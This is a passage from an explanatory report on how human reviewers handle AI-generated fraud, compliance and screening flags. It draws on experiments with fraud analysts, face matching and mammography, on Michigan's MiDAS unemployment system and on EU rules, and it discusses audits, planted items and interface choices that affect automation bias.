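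Banks can file a report on suspicion, without proof. Banks that kept track told the Bank Policy Institute that a median of 4% of their reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Baer put the share at under 10%, and the McKinsey passage implies 10 to 20%. CSBS, the association of American state bank supervisors, says law enforcement uses less than 6%, but its figure also includes routine reports of large cash transactions. All of these sources were arguing for changes to the rules or selling software. A report that nobody followed up may also have been correct, since investigators have limited time and may keep it for later. The precision of money-laundering alerts is therefore unknown, even if most are clearly a waste of time.

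About one in seven alerts that a retail banking analyst sees is reportable, compared with one in 500 for a markets analyst. According to EY, markets divisions commonly go a whole year without an alert that leads to a report. Analysts in such a division work under the conditions that produce the low-prevalence effect and get no practice in recognising a real case.

### What a blocked payment does not show

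When an analyst wrongly approves a payment on a stolen card, the card's owner will probably dispute the charge, and the merchant later learns of the mistake. A rejected payment never goes through, so no dispute can show whether it was fraudulent. An honest customer may complain, but may also pay with another card or shop elsewhere.

When Amarasinghe and colleagues set their costs, they could not tell from the merchant's data how often a wrongly rejected customer completed the purchase another way, so they assumed it happened half the time.

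Their results also show how much the missing outcomes can distort a merchant's picture of its own queue. When analysts could see the model's score, they caught 49.3% of frauds and rejected 12% of honest purchases. At a fraud rate of 15%, 1,000 purchases include 150 frauds. Leaving aside the few escalated cases, the analysts would reject 74 of these frauds and 102 honest purchases. They would approve 748 honest purchases and the other 76 frauds, and the merchant would eventually hear about those 76 frauds.

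If the merchant calculates the fraud rate from approved purchases only, it gets 76/824, or 9.2%. If it counts every rejected purchase as fraud, it gets 252/1,000, or 25%. Its records don't show the true rate, which is 15%. A model trained with every rejected purchase labeled as fraud would learn from 102 honest purchases with the wrong label, so it might flag more purchases like them.

The feedback the analyst gets on her own decisions is just as one-sided. The mistakes she finds out about are mostly payments she should have rejected, which may make her readier to reject the next one. The opposite happens at an identity check. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) point out in *You shall not pass* that a screener who accepts a borrowed ID will probably never see that person again, but someone whose genuine ID she rejects can often produce other proof. The mistakes the screener finds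 out about are false alarms, so she learns to let people through.

Bank employees who review money-laundering alerts get little feedback on either kind of mistake. Food assistance in the United States is an exception, because state auditors re-examine a random sample of cases every month, including cases nobody questioned. They interview each household again and gather new evidence. The sample can reveal both missed errors and needless corrections, but its accuracy depends on how well the auditors can establish the facts.

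### Fraud analysts with and without a score

Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested whether a model's score and an explanation of it improve decisions on card payments. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the earlier one, which used real purchases with middling scores. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that had most influenced the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. Three standard methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the explanations.

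Jesus and colleagues selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, and analysts could only approve or reject them. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the actual fraud rate of 15%, a button for escalating doubtful purchases, and 500 purchases per condition instead of 200 or 300. They also added explanations made of random or irrelevant features as a placebo. For the conditions where analysts saw explanations, the table gives the range across the three real methods.

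| Experiment | What analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest purchases rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 50% fraud | Data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 s |
| 2021, 50% fraud | Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 s |
| 2021, 50% fraud | Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 s |
| Follow-up, 15% fraud | Data only | 76.6% | 49% | 19% | 79.2 s |
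| Follow-up, 15% fraud | Data and score | 82.2% | 49% | 12% | 51.3 s |
| Follow-up, 15% fraud | Data, score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 s |

In the earlier experiment, the score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about that of a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover part of the loss, though the improvement over the score alone could be due to chance. In the follow-up, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, but adding explanations slowed them down again without any reliable gain.

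Accuracy is a poor measure here, however. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every purchase without reading it would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts did in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through wrong decisions, using the costs described above. The loss was 9.5% with data alone, 8.9% with the score and 9.7–11.6% with explanations. None of the differences between the score condition and the others was statistically reliable. The score helped analysts approve more honest purchases but didn't help them catch more frauds, and a missed fraud cost the merchant more than a declined honest purchase.

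The researchers suggest that the model detected the same signals as the analysts. Its score also gave the analysts little further information about these purchases, because every purchase in the main review band had a middling score. A reviewer who sees only such cases is in the same position as the fact-checkers who received an AI estimate near 50%.

Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations. The average times appear to include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated purchase, the researchers' estimate of how long a senior analyst needs. Analysts escalated 5.9% of purchases without the score and 2.2% with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. They were only about six seconds faster on the rest of the work. Fewer escalations are a benefit only if the analysts' new confidence was justified, and the share of frauds they caught hardly changed.

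Explanations also made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME explanations, although their decisions were no better. They recognised that the random and irrelevant explanations were poor, yet the merchant lost about as much revenue with those as with real ones. A company that chooses tools by asking analysts what they find helpful could easily pay for one that only slows them down.

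Amarasinghe and colleagues think the artificial fraud rate may have hurt performance in the earlier experiment, because the analysts were used to a queue where fraud is much less common. The analysts did catch a larger share of frauds in the later experiment, at a 15% fraud rate, than in the earlier one, at 50%, which is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. But by then they also had more experience and could pass on purchases they were unsure about, so the results do not isolate the effect of the fraud rate.

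The conditions also came in a fixed order in both experiments, so practice may explain some of the gain that came with the score. Three analysts are too few to say much about analysts in general, though they were the merchant's entire team. They got no feedback during the experiment, but they normally get regular reviews of their performance and examples of their mistakes.

### Fake IDs when impostors are rare

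Identity checks are a form of fraud review that relies mostly on visual evidence. In three experiments, Weatherford and colleagues asked 259 students whether a photograph showed the same person as the picture on an ID card. The students had no AI help and no time limit. The targets were mismatches, meaning IDs that belonged to someone else.

In the first experiment, both pictures were taken on the same day, and mismatches made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the pairs. Students who saw few mismatches needed stronger evidence before they called an ID fake. In the other two experiments, mismatches made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs, and the pictures were harder to compare because months or years had passed between them. Some students learned after every decision whether they had been right, some learned only of their mistakes, and some got no feedback.

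Feedback did not make students more accurate overall. When one answer was much more common than the other, feedback made them better at judging the common type of pair and worse at judging the rare one. For example, if most IDs were genuine, students with feedback became better at accepting genuine IDs and worse at spotting fakes. With pictures taken at least six months apart, rarity had no reliable effect on students without feedback. With selfies that were at least a year old, rarity changed how readily students called a pair a match even without feedback, though the change seemed larger with it.

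These findings fit the pooled research on feedback described earlier, but the groups were small. Each combination of base rate and feedback had only about nine students, and those in the 10% groups saw ten fakes each. Weatherford and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of airline passengers present someone else's ID. They expect the effect to be stronger at rates that low, but did not test this.

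### Face matching with an AI's help

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026; first published 2025), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, added an AI to the same kind of task. In three online experiments, people without special training saw pairs of faces, each with a program's answer of "match" or "mismatch", which was right about 93% of the time. People generally did better with the program's help than without it, but as a group they never did better than the program alone. They rejected some of its correct answers and accepted many of its wrong ones. In the first experiment, their performance was about 19 percentage points lower when the program was wrong, and worse than when they had no help.

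The second experiment varied the base rate of mismatches. Each of 78 people judged three sets of 40 pairs, with 50%, 10% and 5% mismatches, without knowing these rates. The program made three mistakes in each set, so its accuracy stayed the same, but the value of its "mismatch" verdicts changed with the proportion of mismatches.

| Mismatches among 40 pairs | Program's accuracy | "Mismatch" verdicts that were correct | Accuracy of always answering "match" |
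|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.5% | 18 of 19 | 50% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 3 of 5 | 90% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 1 of 3 | 95% |

Kokje and colleagues found that people leaned more towards "match" when mismatches were rare, but found no reliable effect of the base rate on overall performance or on how people responded to wrong verdicts. With two or four mismatches per set, the experiment was unlikely to detect a change in how well people spot them. More people beat the program in the 5% set (29 of 78) than in the balanced set (13), but anyone who answered "match" every time in the 5% set would also have beaten it, while letting both impostors through.

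A third experiment also showed people the program's similarity score for the two faces. The score made them more confident and raised their overall performance by about one percentage point. It didn't help them reject the program's wrong verdicts, even though most of those had scores close to the cut-off. The explanations in the card-payment experiments also increased confidence more than they improved decisions.

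### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment system shows what can happen when flags become decisions with little or no review. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find fraud in benefit claims. The program compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants questionnaires when the two did not match. If a claimant did not reply in time, the program could find them guilty of fraud. They then had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount, which the state could take from their wages or tax refunds.

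The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from this period. It reported that 85% were wrong in the roughly 40,000 cases the program had decided alone, and 44% were wrong in the roughly 22,600 cases where an employee had played some part. Altogether, about 44,000 of 63,000 findings were wrong.

The program's fraud findings had a precision of 15% when it acted alone and 56% when a person was involved. Human involvement may have prevented many wrongful accusations, but this was not an experiment. The agency may have sent its employees different kinds of cases, and the "some part" they played could be anything from a thorough investigation to a click. Even with a person involved, the results were far too poor to justify a heavy penalty. If a false accusation is only as bad as a missed fraud, which seems to understate its harm, the state should not act unless the chance of fraud in the individual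 case exceeds 50%.

A missing reply was also weak evidence, since people fail to answer letters and online messages for many innocent reasons. An employee who confirmed a finding because the claimant had not replied would have repeated the program's mistake instead of checking the finding.

### When a flagged case gets no ordinary review

Flags can also affect which cases reviewers never examine. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this effect for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, a federal law will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. The rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of benefits. It includes honest mistakes by officials and households, so it does not measure fraud.

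The simulation compares ways to check cases before the state pays. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of an error, and staff search the riskiest ones. In AI-based review, a language model would read the case file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that differs from the payslip. In combined review, staff first check all the AI's flags and then search only unflagged cases, so a flagged case gets no ordinary search even after staff have dealt with the flag.

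No state supplied results from such an AI. Chohlas-Wood took real errors that state auditors had found in their random samples and assumed how well the AI and the staff would handle them:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, and 80% of its flags are correct.
- Staff correct 80% of the flagged errors they check, at five minutes per flag.
- An ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors there.
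- The AI cannot flag something that the household never reported, such as a second job.

Suppose a household has two errors, a mistyped rent payment and an undisclosed job. If the file had no flags, an ordinary search that covered income would have a 50% chance of finding the job. But there is an 80% chance that the AI flags the rent, and if it does, nobody looks for the job. The chance of finding the job falls to 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, and false flags elsewhere in the file would reduce it further. This happens even though the rent flag is correct, because the agency's procedure ends the search after a flag. A box on one part of a mammogram can similarly draw attention away from a cancer elsewhere, but in that case it is the reviewer who stops searching.

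Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that start at or above the 6% threshold, combined review still brings 26 below it under the main assumptions, compared with 25 for risk-based review and 19 for AI-based review. Combined review falls short only in the District of Columbia, where it eliminates 55% of error dollars and about 57% is needed, partly because of the missing search of flagged cases. Where both combined and risk-based review succeed, risk-based review typically takes about seven times as much staff time.

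Chohlas-Wood also tested a procedure in which staff follow the risk ranking throughout and search the unflagged parts of flagged cases. This procedure brings all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold but usually costs more. The original procedure depends heavily on how well staff handle flags. If they correct only 60% of the flagged errors they check, it succeeds in 24 jurisdictions. If the AI flags only 60% of detectable errors, it succeeds in 25, because staff can still do an ordinary search of cases without flags.

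The simulation's most generous assumption may be that 80% of flags are correct, a figure it never varies. At that precision, staff spend about eight minutes on flags for each error they correct. If 14% of flags were correct, matching the share of alerts that led to a report in EY's retail banks, they would spend about 45 minutes. The simulation also assumes that staff correct the same share of errors however many false flags they have seen. The experiments on false alarms give some reason to doubt this.

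### What EU law requires of human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing unemployment benefits is such an effect, but having a single purchase blocked may not be. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

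This article has no general exemption for fraud detection. The regulation's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise, so the rules for fraud detection depend partly on national law.

A decision still counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if a reviewer merely approves what the software proposes. The European data protection authorities call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The case concerned credit, but by the same reasoning, a fraud score might count as the decision if analysts almost always follow it.

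The AI Act takes a different approach and attaches duties to uses that it lists as high-risk. Its treatment of the three queues is uneven:

- **Card payments and money laundering.** The list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness but expressly leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. It does not name banks' monitoring for money laundering either.
- **Benefit claims.** The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A program like MiDAS would probably fall under it. A supplier can argue that a tool only prepares a human assessment, but not if the tool profiles people.
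- **Identity checks.** The list leaves out biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as in the face-matching experiments.

Under Article 14, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. People must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly mentions. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules do not set a minimum for how many wrong flags reviewers must catch, so an agency could give its staff the power to overrule a system without checking whether they use that power well.

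The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). For the uses listed above, the new date is 2 December 2027.

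## Which changes help reviewers use flags well?

An organisation can try to improve flag review by training its reviewers, redesigning their screens or changing which items reviewers see. To tell whether a change works, it has to measure how good the reviewers' decisions are, and the easiest figures to collect don't measure this.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

A review tool can easily count how many flags reviewers uphold (the agreement rate) and how many they dismiss (the override rate). Neither rate shows whether the decisions were right. In the worked example's flag-only queue, the careful reviewer dismisses 84% of the flags. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she is right to dismiss them on the evidence she has, though her override rate may look like distrust of the classifier. If she had to review all 100,000 items, she could mark everything harmless without looking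 and agree with the classifier 94.6% of the time while catching no harmful items.

Changes in these rates are just as hard to interpret. If reviewers dismiss more flags after a training course, they may have become better at recognising false ones, or they may be rushing. The classifier may also have started raising more false flags. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to determine which items in a sample actually broke the rules or were fraudulent.

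### Auditing a sample of decisions

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items shows how many violations the classifier misses, but the sample has to be large. In the worked example, about one unflagged item in 1,900 is a violation, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none 59% of the time. An auditor who found none could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, the classifier would have missed about 284 violations, and its hit rate would be 61% instead of 90%.

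Auditors can learn more from the same number of items by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. Suppose the 5,000 unflagged items with the highest scores include 30 of the 50 missed violations. A random sample of 1,000 of those items would contain six violations on average, which the auditors would multiply by five to estimate the total of 30. They still need to sample items with lower scores, because the classifier's worst mistakes are violations it rates as almost certainly harmless.

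Auditors also make mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged items contains 0.5 real violations on average, but an auditor who wrongly marks 10% of harmless items would report about 100 false ones. Someone therefore has to check each item the auditor marks before counting it as a violation the classifier missed.

In a blind second review, another person judges the item without seeing the first decision or the flag. If two reviewers had the skill assumed in the example and made independent errors, they would disagree about 1,010 of the 5,425 flagged items (19%), including about 115 violations. A third person would have to settle each disagreement. Both reviewers would miss only about ten of the 450 flagged violations. Two real reviewers would probably miss more of the same violations. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work in which a second searcher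 tended to miss the same rare targets as the first. Hiding the flag also matters because a second reviewer who sees it could repeat the first reviewer's mistake for the same reason.

Planted items have a known answer, so an organisation can calculate a reviewer's hit rate directly from them. With 200 planted violations and a true hit rate of 85%, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The set should also include harmless items, or a reviewer who marks everything as a violation will get a perfect score. For a mixed queue, the set should include violations that the classifier missed, because reviewers may do much worse on those.

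Planting items can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If the organisation added one planted violation for every 20 flagged items, the base rate in the flag-only queue would rise from 8.3% to 12.7%. That increase alone might make reviewers less strict.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the two measures that von Felten and colleagues used in their study of disease diagnosis. Both measures compare a reviewer's answers before and after seeing the AI's advice.

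relative AI reliance = times she switched to the AI's right answer / times she was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times she kept her right answer / times she was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 planted items and disagrees with the AI about 30 of them. The AI is right on ten of those, and she switches to its answer on six, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. She is right on the other 20 and keeps her answer on 15, so her relative self-reliance is 0.75. In total she changes eleven answers, six from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, so her accuracy rises by only one percentage point.

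The sum of the two measures shows whether she switched on the right items. Switching at random gives a sum of about 1, whatever the rate. For example, someone who switched at random on a third of the disagreements would score about 0.33 and 0.67. This reviewer's scores add up to 1.35, so she could to some extent tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. In the study by von Felten and colleagues, the sums were 1.13 with the balanced assistant and 0.87 with the one that predicted dengue too often.

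The measures give equal weight to a missed violation and a wrongful removal, and they leave out items that both the reviewer and the AI get wrong. An organisation can deal with the first problem by calculating the scores separately for violations and harmless items. Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the flag may also change how they use it.

### Feedback on planted items

Planted items can train reviewers as well as test them. In their Study 2, Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 workers judged whether white blood cells were blast cells, without AI flags. A third of the images had known answers, and workers got feedback only on those. The other two-thirds represented the real work, and 20% of those images showed blast cells.

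The researchers set the share of blast cells among the images with feedback at 20% for some workers and 50% for others. Some workers answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast.

When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, individual workers missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the real work and wrongly marked 10–15% of the other cells as blast cells. Workers with balanced feedback missed fewer blast cells but raised more false alarms. Balanced feedback also raised the share of blast cells among all the images workers saw from 20% to 30%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blast cells.

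Epping and colleagues then combined nine workers' answers for each image. In the groups whose feedback contained 20% blast cells, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blast cells. Averages of nine probabilities missed fewer, because a worker who said 40% contributed more to the average than one who said 5%, even though both would have answered "no".

The researchers also corrected the probabilities with a standard formula:

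log(corrected odds) = α × log(original odds) + β.

They chose α and β by comparing the answers on the feedback images with the truth. Raising β makes every estimate higher, and raising α moves estimates further from the middle. For example, with invented values of α = 2 and β = 2.25, an average of 36% becomes 75%, while an average of 10% stays at about 10%.

Correcting each worker's probabilities separately raised the share of blast cells that individuals missed to 58%, as one would expect if the correction made those probabilities more realistic. The researchers counted a cell as a blast only if its probability exceeded 50%, and a doubtful cell rarely has that high a chance of being one when only a fifth of cells are blasts.

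Averaging the corrected probabilities did not help by itself. The averages were consistently too low, and about three-quarters of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. When the researchers applied the formula again to the averages, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. This procedure needs nine people for each item and a good supply of items with known answers. With these error rates, 88% of the cells labelled as blasts are blasts when the base rate is 20%, but only 13% would be at a base rate of 0.5%.

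The improvement carried over to classifiers trained on the labels. A network trained on the combined yes-or-no answers missed 24% of blast cells. Among the networks for the groups with 20% feedback, the one trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest. Epping and colleagues recommend separate sets of planted items for training and for monitoring. The training set can contain extra targets, but the monitoring set should match the real base rate.

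Planted targets had worse side effects in experiments by Chen and Howe. They tested whether one reader who also sees many extra targets could replace the two readers who check each mammogram in Australian breast screening. Students searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a target. In one condition, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and participants used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

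The first experiment used letters as targets. People with the extra images probably found more targets, but they may also have raised more false alarms, and it was unclear whether their d′ had improved. The second experiment used blurred discs that resembled tumours. The false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. At a base rate of 4%, a false-alarm rate of 20% means that only about one in six positive decisions is correct, even if people find every target. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

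The conditions they compared differed in more than the planted targets. In the condition with extra images, one reviewer checked each positive answer and a second checked those the first had rejected, so an answer stood if either reviewer agreed with it. This lenient rule may have let through false alarms that a stricter one would have stopped. Every image with feedback contained a target, so people never learned when they had raised a false alarm. By contrast, the training images on DiagnosUs included harmless cells as well as targets.

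Short bursts of images in which targets are common may do better. The bursts that helped in the 2007 luggage experiment were ten blocks of 40 images, half of them with a target, among 1,000 images with a base rate of 2%. Those bursts left d′ about the same, but according to Chen and Howe, later studies of cervical-smear specialists and baggage screeners found that bursts also improved d′. The effect wears off within a few dozen images, so reviewers would need regular bursts.

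### Showing reviewers their own accuracy and the AI's

People who rely too little on a good AI might change their behaviour if they knew how much better it was than they were. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* with eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer in MRI scans. In the first part, the radiologists judged each of 75 patients, saw the AI's prediction and could then change their answer. About 31% of the patients had clinically significant cancer.

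At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw a summary of how accurate they had been alone and with the AI, and how accurate the AI had been by itself. They had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. They then judged 100 patients, this time with the AI's prediction on screen from the start. Fifty patients appeared in both parts, which allows a direct comparison.

| Results for the 50 shared patients | Correct | Cancers found | Patients without cancer cleared |
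|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% | 81% | 54% |
| Radiologists, AI shown after their first answer | 65.7% | 86% | 56% |
| Radiologists, after the accuracy summary and with the AI shown first | 64.7% | 87.5% | 54% |
| AI alone | 70.0% | 94% | 59% |

The differences between the two middle rows could all be due to chance. The radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second part (78% of cases compared with 76%), but they did not become more accurate. When they overruled it in the second part, they were right only 35% of the time. The accuracy summary and the earlier display of the prediction were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and one might have helped while the other did harm.

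In the first part, the radiologists disagreed with the AI about 22.6 of the 75 patients on average and changed their answer for only 4.6. On the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, the published averages imply a relative AI reliance of about 0.25 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.87. The radiologists kept most of their right answers but rejected about three-quarters of the AI's useful corrections.

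Reviewers can use a summary of the AI's accuracy to decide whether to follow it more or less often, but not to decide which cases to follow it on. The game-show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues had a clearer result because its worst AI was so bad that relying on it less was an improvement. For a classifier that is useful on some items and misleading on others, reviewers would need separate accuracy figures for different kinds of item.

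### Showing the flag before or after a first judgement

A flag tends to have more influence when it appears before the reviewer looks at an item. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) tested this with clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk about sharing a cash prize, then secretly choose to "split" or "steal". If only one steals, that contestant takes everything. Nearly all contestants suggest they will split, but 46% steal.

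In an earlier test, people guessed the contestants' choices correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for an algorithm that used facial expressions, speech and details such as age. In the main experiment, 597 people each watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. For two of the three groups, the algorithm flagged the contestants in four clips, two as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely. Three of the four flags were correct, though participants did not know this. One group saw the flags before the clip and the other saw them afterwards. The table compares both groups' answers with those of the third group, which saw the same clips without flags.

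| When people saw the flag | Estimated chance of stealing, "unlikely" flag | Estimated chance of stealing, "likely" flag | Correct, "unlikely" flag | Correct, "likely" flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 44% | 63% | 41% |
| Before the clip | 27% | 65% | 67% | 61% |
| After the clip | 36% | 53% | 63% | 47% |

Flags influenced people's estimates much more when shown before the clip than after it. Only "likely to steal" flags shown before the clip reliably improved accuracy. Even people who saw the flags first judged only 64% of flagged clips correctly, but they would have judged 75% correctly by following every flag.

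Both groups had similar views of the algorithm's accuracy. Those who saw the clip first had more confidence in their own judgement, which fits the idea that people defend an opinion once they have formed it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also reviewed 13 earlier studies. Advice changed people's decisions in all nine studies where it came first, but had little effect in the four where it came later. The studies covered very different tasks, from choosing insurance to sentencing, so timing may not be the only reason for the difference.

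Giving flags more influence helps only when they are accurate enough to justify it. The algorithm's flags were right three times out of four, and people were little better than chance without them. In the worked example, only 8.3% of flags are correct and the reviewer is fairly skilled, so seeing a flag early could lead her to uphold more false ones. When flags appear late, reviewers may instead reject correct ones.

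When a queue contains only flagged items, reviewers know that every item has a flag, so an organisation cannot hide the flag by showing it later. The organisation would have to mix in unflagged items, or at least hold back the score and any highlighted words until the reviewer had answered.

### Warnings about wrong flags

Researchers at the University of Warwick tested whether warnings make people rely less on wrong prompts. In each of three experiments, about 40 volunteers with no medical training looked for cancers in mammograms, some of which were marked with a red box. The boxes were as accurate as in the Warwick experiments described earlier, so 60% of the cancers were inside one.

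In the first experiment, half of the volunteers read that the boxes were very helpful and half read that the boxes could cause people to miss cancers. The two groups performed about equally well. The second experiment used stronger wording. One group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used, while the other read that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms on healthy mammograms with a box, without missing more of the correctly marked cancers.

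Half of the mammograms in that experiment showed cancer. When the researchers repeated it with cancer in 10% of the mammograms, the warning still reduced false alarms but had no detectable effect on misses. People told to ignore the boxes still responded to them. None of the experiments included a group that read no message, so the difference may come partly from the encouragement making people rely on the boxes more.

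Telling reviewers to ignore flags would also waste useful evidence, because mammograms with a box were much more likely to show cancer than those without one. A moderation team could instead tell reviewers what share of flags is wrong and which kinds of post the classifier most often gets wrong, but the Warwick experiments did not test advice this specific.

### Messages for items without a flag

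Another set of Warwick experiments replaced the boxes with short messages beside the image. The 152 participants each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The AI suggested cancer for 20 of those 30 and for 90 of the other 270, so only 18% of its warnings were correct.

Some participants saw a message only when the AI suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every mammogram, including ones saying that cancer was absent or unlikely. The second group missed more cancers overall and had a larger gap in misses between mammograms with and without a warning. False alarms did not differ reliably between the groups. Explicit reassurance seems to have made people rely more on the AI when it found nothing.

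The wording of the warning had less consistent effects. "Cancer Likely" reduced the gap in misses compared with "Cancer Present", but people who saw "Cancer Present" only on suspicious mammograms missed the fewest cancers of the four groups. A separate group of fewer than 40 people saw each version, and nobody did the task without AI. The results are still a reason not to label unflagged items in a mixed queue "no violation found".

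### Showing how strong the evidence is

An ordinary box or flag does not show how strong the evidence is. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) tried soft highlighting, which makes each part of an image more or less conspicuous according to the classifier's confidence that it contains a target.

In Kneusel and Mozer's first experiment, 25 people recruited online had 15 seconds to find ten handwritten 2s among 100 digits. A simulated classifier highlighted the digits by making likely targets dark and unlikely ones pale. Better classifiers helped more, but even one with a d′ of 0.75, far worse than the classifier in the worked example, helped a little. With its highlighting, people took 10.7 seconds to find eight targets, compared with 11.4 seconds without highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer warn that they analysed this small difference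 in several ways.

Soft highlighting also reportedly did better than boxes in tests with both artificial and natural images. But in the first experiment, people knew that every display contained ten targets, so they never had to decide that there was nothing to find. Much of the difficulty with rare targets arises in making that decision. Soft highlighting could also make a target harder to see if the classifier wrongly rated it as unlikely, because that target would be pale.

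Scores for whole items can give reviewers the same kind of information. Calibrated coarsening replaces a detailed score with a few bands and shows the reviewer what share of past flags in each band was correct. The invented figures below divide the worked example's 5,425 flags into three bands.

| Band | Flags | Violations | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 425 | 200 | 47% |
| Middle | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
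| Low | 4,000 | 100 | 2.5% |

Suppose again that a reviewer loses ten points for a miss and one for a false alarm. If she has no time to read the posts, she should uphold the flags in the high and middle bands, because the share of correct flags in each is above the 9.1% threshold. She would lose 2,075 points. Without the bands, the best she could do is dismiss every flag and lose 4,500.

The gain is smaller if she reads the posts. With independent errors, her loss falls from about 1,173 points to 1,075. She should now uphold flags on harmless-looking posts in the high band, since they have a 13% chance of being violations. She should still uphold flags on suspicious-looking posts in the low band, where the chance is 18%, so a reviewer who took "low" to mean "safe" would miss the violations among them.

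People may not use the bands this well. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants did no better with three broad levels than with exact estimates. The organisation would also have to update the percentages whenever the base rate or the classifier changed.

### Changing the threshold

Raising the classifier's threshold gives reviewers fewer false flags without requiring them to change how they work. With the stricter threshold described earlier, the classifier catches 70% of violations instead of 90%, but the queue shrinks from 5,425 items to about 1,150.

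If the reviewer's skill stays the same, the stricter threshold means she catches about 298 violations instead of 383 and wrongly removes about 80 posts instead of 498. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if missing a violation is less than about five times as bad as wrongly removing a post.

But her hit rate may depend on how common violations are in the queue. If she caught 85% of flagged violations in the short queue but less than 66% in the long one, she would catch more violations with the stricter threshold. Drops this large occur in experiments on rare targets, so the organisation should measure her hit rate at both thresholds. It could also use the time saved to review each flagged item more than once or to audit unflagged items.

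### Automating the confident cases

Software can also decide the cases where its confidence is highest and leave the rest to people. This division produced the best results in the fact-checking experiment. It stops reviewers from overruling the AI when it is almost certainly right, but also from catching the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

An organisation that automates these decisions should keep sending a random sample of them to people who do not know what the software decided. Suppose the software clears 50,000 posts and 0.1% of them are violations. A random sample of 3,000 would contain three violations on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. The reviewers would also need to know that nearly every post in the sample is harmless, and people miss the most targets under these conditions.

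### Combining independent judgements

Instead of showing the AI's opinion to the reviewer, an organisation can collect both judgements separately and combine them afterwards. The reviewer then cannot anchor on the AI's answer, stop searching because of its marks or give its score the wrong weight. If the errors are independent, the calculation follows Bayes' rule:

log(final odds) = log(odds at the base rate) + log(reviewer factor) + log(AI factor).

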